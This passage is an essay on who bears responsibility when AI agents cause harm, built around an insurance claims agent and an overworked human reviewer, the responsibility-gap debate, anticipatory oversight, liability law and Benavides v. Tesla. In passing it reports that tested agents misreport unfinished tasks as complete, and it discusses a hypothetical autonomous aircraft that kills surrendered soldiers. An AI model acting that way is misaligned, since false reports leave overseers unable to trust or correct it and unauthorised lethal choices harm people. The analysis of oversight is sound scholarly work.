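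Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that different causal models can fit the same probabilities but imply different things about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Even if we knew that an agent denies a certain kind of claim exactly 60% of the time, we couldn't tell from that whether it would have denied a particular claim after a small change to the file.

An auditor also can't re-run a tired reviewer's decision. They can still test whether the approval mattered by setting H to 0 and running the rest. But to test whether the insurer's time limit mattered, they would need to know what this reviewer would have done that afternoon with 12 minutes instead of 48 seconds. Asking the reviewer to look again won't work if they now know that the denial was wrong. An audit that reports only the causes it can confirm by re-running would therefore include the reviewer's approval and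 leave out the insurer's time limit.

An investigator could instead have other reviewers check similar denials under both time limits. If these reviewers caught 80% of the wrong denials in 12 minutes and almost none in 48 seconds, the insurer's time limit would have an expected degree of responsibility of about 0.8 for any one wrong denial. That figure is less certain than the reviewer's 1, but much closer to the truth than leaving the insurer out.

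## Who takes the AI's share?

For a wrong denial in the claims case, most of the measures assign the AI agent substantial responsibility. Its degree of responsibility is 1, its Shapley share is 1/2 if the reviewer is the only other party, and it accounts for 0.86 of the decisions under the ResQu model. But the patient cannot collect compensation from it. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. They argue that an AI system is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose not to act as it does.

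Philosophers disagree about who bears the AI's share of responsibility. Some think no one does. Others think developers and deployers already bear all of it, and a few think an AI system could one day bear some of it itself.

### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm that it seems someone should answer for, though no person meets the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn create such gaps. Normally, a manual describes how a machine behaves, and anyone who operates the machine as described takes over control and responsibility from its maker. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. But no manual can describe the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning after it is sold.

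One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings while in use. The mistake also does not show that the design was bad, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it will have to face the responsibility gap.

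In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, he considers making a human expert verify every result and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the software is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. He does not discuss cases in between, such as the claims case, where the insurer has an expert who can check only 40 of the 300 denials. That expert is responsible on paper for all 300 but lacks the control that would justify this.

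Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. He rejects each candidate for responsibility:

- The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. In any case, an autonomous machine can by definition make choices they did not predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
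- The commanding officer accepted a risk, like an officer who fires artillery that may land off target. But the aircraft picks its own targets, and the more it does so, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices.
- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it. That would require it to suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy, and that would leave us owing it something if it turned out to be innocent.

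Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He holds that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow doubts that human approval will solve the problem for long, because the pace of combat will leave too little time for it. The problem can remain even when a person makes the final decision. He gives the example of a fighter pilot who decides to shoot at another aircraft because an AI system has marked it as hostile, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the system was wrong. A reviewer with 48 seconds to approve a denial depends on the agent in much the same way.

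The inference from unpredictable actions to a lack of control is too quick in both arguments. The insurer can forecast how many denials will be wrong, though not which ones, and it decides how many people will check them. That is enough foresight and control to blame it for the errors, just as a restaurant that knowingly serves bad oysters is to blame even if it can't predict which customer will fall ill.

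A small responsibility gap may remain. On the earlier assumptions, better testing by the developer and careful checks of every denial would together have prevented 92% of the wrong denials. The other 8% would still have affected about one patient every four working days. If running the agent was reasonable despite that risk, perhaps nobody is to blame for those denials, but that does not excuse the 92% that could have been prevented.

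### Signing a blank check

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. Under their "blank check" proposal, a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for the robots' actions.

High standing matters here because it usually comes with power. An insurance executive who accepted responsibility for the agent's mistakes could also hire more reviewers or switch the agent off. A reviewer whose contract makes them accountable for every approval has accepted similar open-ended responsibility without the power to do either.

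*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines the more basic question of whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by performing a speech act. If words alone were enough, a new job description could do as much harm as an impossible duty in Audita's register. Accepting responsibility should therefore count for much more when the person could have reduced the risk and was free to refuse.

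### No gap, but too many people to ask

Kiener, a leading defender of the opposite view, argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He asks whether someone is answerable, in roughly Duff's sense of owing an explanation, rather than whether they are to blame. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He calls this *strict moral answerability* because it requires no fault.

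His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason you fail to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. If you can't take your children to the beach today, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer save the child, but he can explain what happened, assure the parents that he was careful and acknowledge his part in it.

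In Kiener's AI example, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but that occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, and that testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed to it can be too.

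On this account, someone is either answerable or not, but the duty to answer can be stronger or weaker. Kiener suggests that when one person is more responsible than others, it may be appropriate to approach that person first. This is a modest and sensible use for a graded measure. In the claims case, a patient could start with the insurer, whose blameworthiness was 0.0064 per denial under the earlier assumptions, and then turn to the reviewer, whose figure was 0.002.

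Kiener's view does not fully answer Matthias and Sparrow, because everyone who is answerable may have a perfect excuse. Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and Kiener's account can give them that. But Sparrow also wants someone who could deserve punishment. The remaining disagreement is whether every serious harm must have such a person behind it. The lorry driver's case suggests not, and inventing a culprit would be worse than accepting that there is none.

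### Could the AI answer for itself?

Christian List defends this possibility in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He points out that we already hold companies responsible as non-human agents. A company can have goals, form judgments through its procedures and act on them, even though it has no mind apart from those of its members. List tentatively argues that an AI system could also be a responsible agent if it could make moral judgments and act on them. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they met this standard or if some arrangement transferred liability to someone else.

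Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be moral agents but attribute this to the people in them, who act voluntarily. An AI system has no such people. This is a good reply to the comparison with companies, but it doesn't settle whether an AI system could ever act voluntarily itself. Some AI systems already refuse requests, and explaining why those refusals aren't choices would require a theory of choice.

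Punishment is another obstacle. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's point the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Fines work on companies because owners and managers lose money and change what the company does. An insurer could retrain or delete its agent after a wrong denial, but that looks more like repairing a machine than punishing a wrongdoer.

Compensation is easier, since a law could require every agent to have its own fund or insurance policy. But the money would come from whoever built or deployed the agent, so the law would be charging them indirectly. They might also pay too little. If an agent's fund held $1 million and the agent caused $50 million of harm, the company behind it would have a strong incentive to argue that the agent was responsible.

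### Setting the terms in advance

If the people behind the system have to answer for it, they need a realistic way to oversee it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that watching an agent and stepping in is not enough. Approving each action removes the benefit of having an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern of actions afterwards may come too late. The paper proposes adding *anticipatory oversight*, in which a person sets the terms before the agent starts work.

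Those terms form a *normative agenda*, which contains the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a human. The person then repeatedly inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would never have agreed to this pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it. Once she sees it, she can tell the agent to give students priority.

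The claims case shows how much this could help. Suppose all the wrong denials involve one type of claim, which makes up 5% of the total. A reviewer who carefully checks 40 random denials a day will find about six errors in 20 working days, all of that type. If the insurer then has the agent send every denial of that type for a careful check, the reviewer gets 15 a day. Checking them takes three hours and stops 2.4 wrong denials a day, compared with eight hours and 0.32 for the random checks. Real errors are rarely so concentrated, and the reviewer's findings can't be used this way unless someone has the authority to change the agent's instructions.

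According to Baum and colleagues, responsibility then depends on what went wrong. A person who set a reasonable agenda and inspected the results properly must still answer for a harm, but without blame. A careless agenda or careless inspection can make that person blameworthy. If the agent fails to follow a reasonable agenda because of its design, the provider has to answer. More than one of these can apply, and each party then answers for the whole harm, not a fraction of it.

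One objection is that this merely moves the crumple zone from the person who approves decisions to the person who writes the agenda. After an accident, almost any omission from the agenda will look negligent. Baum and colleagues reply that their account separates having to answer for an accident from being at fault for it, so someone who wrote the agenda and could not have anticipated the problem has an excuse. That is right in principle, but an investigator who knows the outcome may not find the excuse convincing.

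Their theory also does not fully fit the claims case. It covers one person who directs an agent, and they say it needs more work before it applies to an institution or to several people who share oversight. The claims case involves both, since the insurer sets the terms while the reviewer sees the results and takes part in the decisions. Giving the insurer the duties of the person who writes the agenda would go beyond what they defend, though it seems natural.

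Their most demanding conclusion is that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until someone can properly oversee it. They cite a test of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. Inspection that relies on such reports is not worth much. On this view, the insurer's first mistake was to start using the agent with only one reviewer, before there were any recommendations to approve.

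### When is it wrong to accept an impossible job?

The reviewer did not decide to deploy the agent, but did agree to review 600 recommendations a day. Nobody could check that many properly. Porter and colleagues add that a role should not conflict with the person's other duties, and here meeting the quota conflicts with checking carefully. This is mainly a criticism of the insurer. Whether it also applies to the reviewer depends on what else the reviewer could have done.

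Suppose that if the reviewer had turned the job down, the insurer would have hired someone else who worked the same way. Refusing would not have protected any patients, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure the reviewer's blameworthiness for accepting is 0. If the insurer needed a doctor's signature and no other doctor would have agreed, accepting made a large difference, and only what the reviewer would have lost by refusing could reduce the blame.

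Speaking up is usually a better alternative than refusing. Suppose a reviewer who carefully checks 40 denials a day tells the insurer in writing that the other 260 go through unread. If there is a 10% chance that the insurer responds by hiring enough people to check everything, the expected reduction in wrong denials is

0.1 × (2.68 − 0.60) = 0.21 per day

One email achieves about two-thirds as much as the reviewer does by checking carefully all day. Unless the reviewer has good reason to fear being fired, sending it is so easy that the effort hardly reduces the blame for staying silent.

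It is worse if the reviewer signs a statement that they have examined each file. This misleads patients and regulators, and it lets the insurer present the arrangement as a safeguard. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation appears to exercise control but does not. Someone who knowingly takes part is to blame for the deception, even if they could not have stopped most of the wrong denials. The insurer is normally more to blame because it designed the arrangement.

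### How the law divides a loss

A court must settle compensation, because the patient bears any loss that no one else pays for. Chockler and Halpern use an example to show how their formula differs from the law. Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which suggests that each should pay $50. But Chockler and Halpern note that, under a standard principle of American law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury.

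Under *joint and several liability*, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy is broke. Under *several liability*, each person pays only their own part. Under *comparative fault*, a judge or jury decides how large the parts are by giving each party a percentage. The rules on liability then determine who bears the loss if one of them can't pay. Many American states have restricted joint liability.

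Under the earlier Shapley shares, the reviewer owes $1,094 of the $10,000 due to the patient, and the developer owes $8,906. In practice the insurer would usually pay the reviewer's part.

| Rule | Developer can pay | Developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Patient receives $10,000, and the reviewer's side ends up paying $1,094 | Patient receives $10,000, all from the reviewer's side |
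| Several liability | Patient receives $10,000, of which the reviewer's side pays $1,094 | Patient receives $1,094 |

An AI agent can't pay compensation, so assigning it a share of the responsibility would have the same effect as assigning one to a bankrupt defendant. If a court gave the agent half the responsibility under several liability, the patient would lose half the compensation. Under joint liability, the human parties would pay the agent's half, and a reviewer with a small share could owe everything. Either result is a good reason to divide the agent's share among the organisations behind it before calculating what anyone owes.

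That requires a record of which organisation supplied what. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a record *decision–action lineage*, an auditable chain from the source data through the decision to its effects.

The developer might also argue that the reviewer's approval broke the chain of causes. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, in which A drops a lighted cigarette near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that only B caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern say that A is also a cause if B would not have started a fire without seeing A's. (They give A a degree of 1/2, but by their formula it should be 1, since the forest would then have survived without the cigarette.)

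B's oil is a poor comparison for the reviewer's approval. B acted deliberately and independently of any job that A had given him, while a reviewer who approves a denial in 48 seconds is doing what the system's designers expected. Treating the two alike would push the whole loss onto the reviewer's side.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide the loss from a fatal crash between a driver and the maker of his car's driving system. George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and so was overriding part of the system. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers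 use it on unsuitable roads.

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, and because Florida generally uses several liability, Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, so the final amounts may differ.

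The split does not match the degree of responsibility, which would give 50% each, as in the Tempe crash, if an attentive driver or a safer system would each have prevented the harm. The Shapley value can produce the jury's figures, but only with suitable assumptions. Suppose an attentive driver would certainly have prevented the crash, and a better system would have done so with probability q. The shares are

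Tesla: ½ × q + ½ × 0 = q/2

Driver: ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 − q/2

Tesla's share is 33% if q is 0.66. Nothing suggests that the jurors reasoned like this, and other formulas could produce the same split with other inputs.

The verdict is closest in spirit to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness, because negligence also depends on what a party could have done instead, how much that would have reduced the risk and how great a burden it would have been. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which someone is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Keeping one's eyes on the road takes almost no effort, which may explain why the jury gave the driver the larger share. But a jury that used the measure would still need a way to turn its figures into percentages.

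The punitive damages punish Tesla for its own conduct, so the driver's 67% share of responsibility does not reduce them. As a result, Tesla owed about 74% of all the money the jury awarded, although it had only 33% of the responsibility for the crash. Someone who rejects the idea of a fixed sum of blame would want this result, in which only the compensation is divided.

### Do new laws protect the overseer?

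The EU's AI Act specifies who must make oversight possible, but not who pays after an accident. As Baum and colleagues explain, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, and to give those people authority and support. An insurer that allowed its reviewer 48 seconds per decision would find it hard to claim that it had given enough support.

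As written, the Act shifts the burden from the overseer towards the two organisations, but it could have the opposite effect if a deployer appoints an overseer to comply with the law and later blames that person. These duties also might not apply to the insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but doesn't mention claims handling.

The duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the relevant date, overseers in the EU cannot rely on Articles 14 and 26 to show that their employer broke the law.

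The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps overseers more in disputes about money. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

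Under Article 13, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If the claims agent were defective and a patient's health suffered, the developer could not use the reviewer's approval to pay the patient less. This moves the burden away from the overseer. But the patient could still sue the reviewer or the insurer for negligence, and an agent that is right 99% of the time might not count as defective.

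The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have given victims who had to prove fault access to evidence, and it would have let courts presume a link between the fault and the AI system's output. Without it, the person who made the last visible decision remains an easier target than the developer, so the withdrawal leaves slightly more of the burden on overseers.

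But the loss to someone like the reviewer is small, because a recital to the proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human made the decision. The reason given was that the harm is easy to trace to the human, which is also the reasoning behind a crumple zone.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the human. When a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat (the *user-in-charge*) is immune from prosecution for how it drives. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, answers to the regulator for the car's driving instead. Parliament has therefore decided in advance who takes the AI's share, at least outside the civil courts.

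The immunity would not have helped Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, because her test car still needed her to supervise it. It also doesn't cover everything a user-in-charge does. The car can issue a demand to take over, and the human becomes responsible for the driving again when the handover period ends. A short handover period could put people in the position of the Air France pilots, with legal control of a vehicle they had no time to understand.
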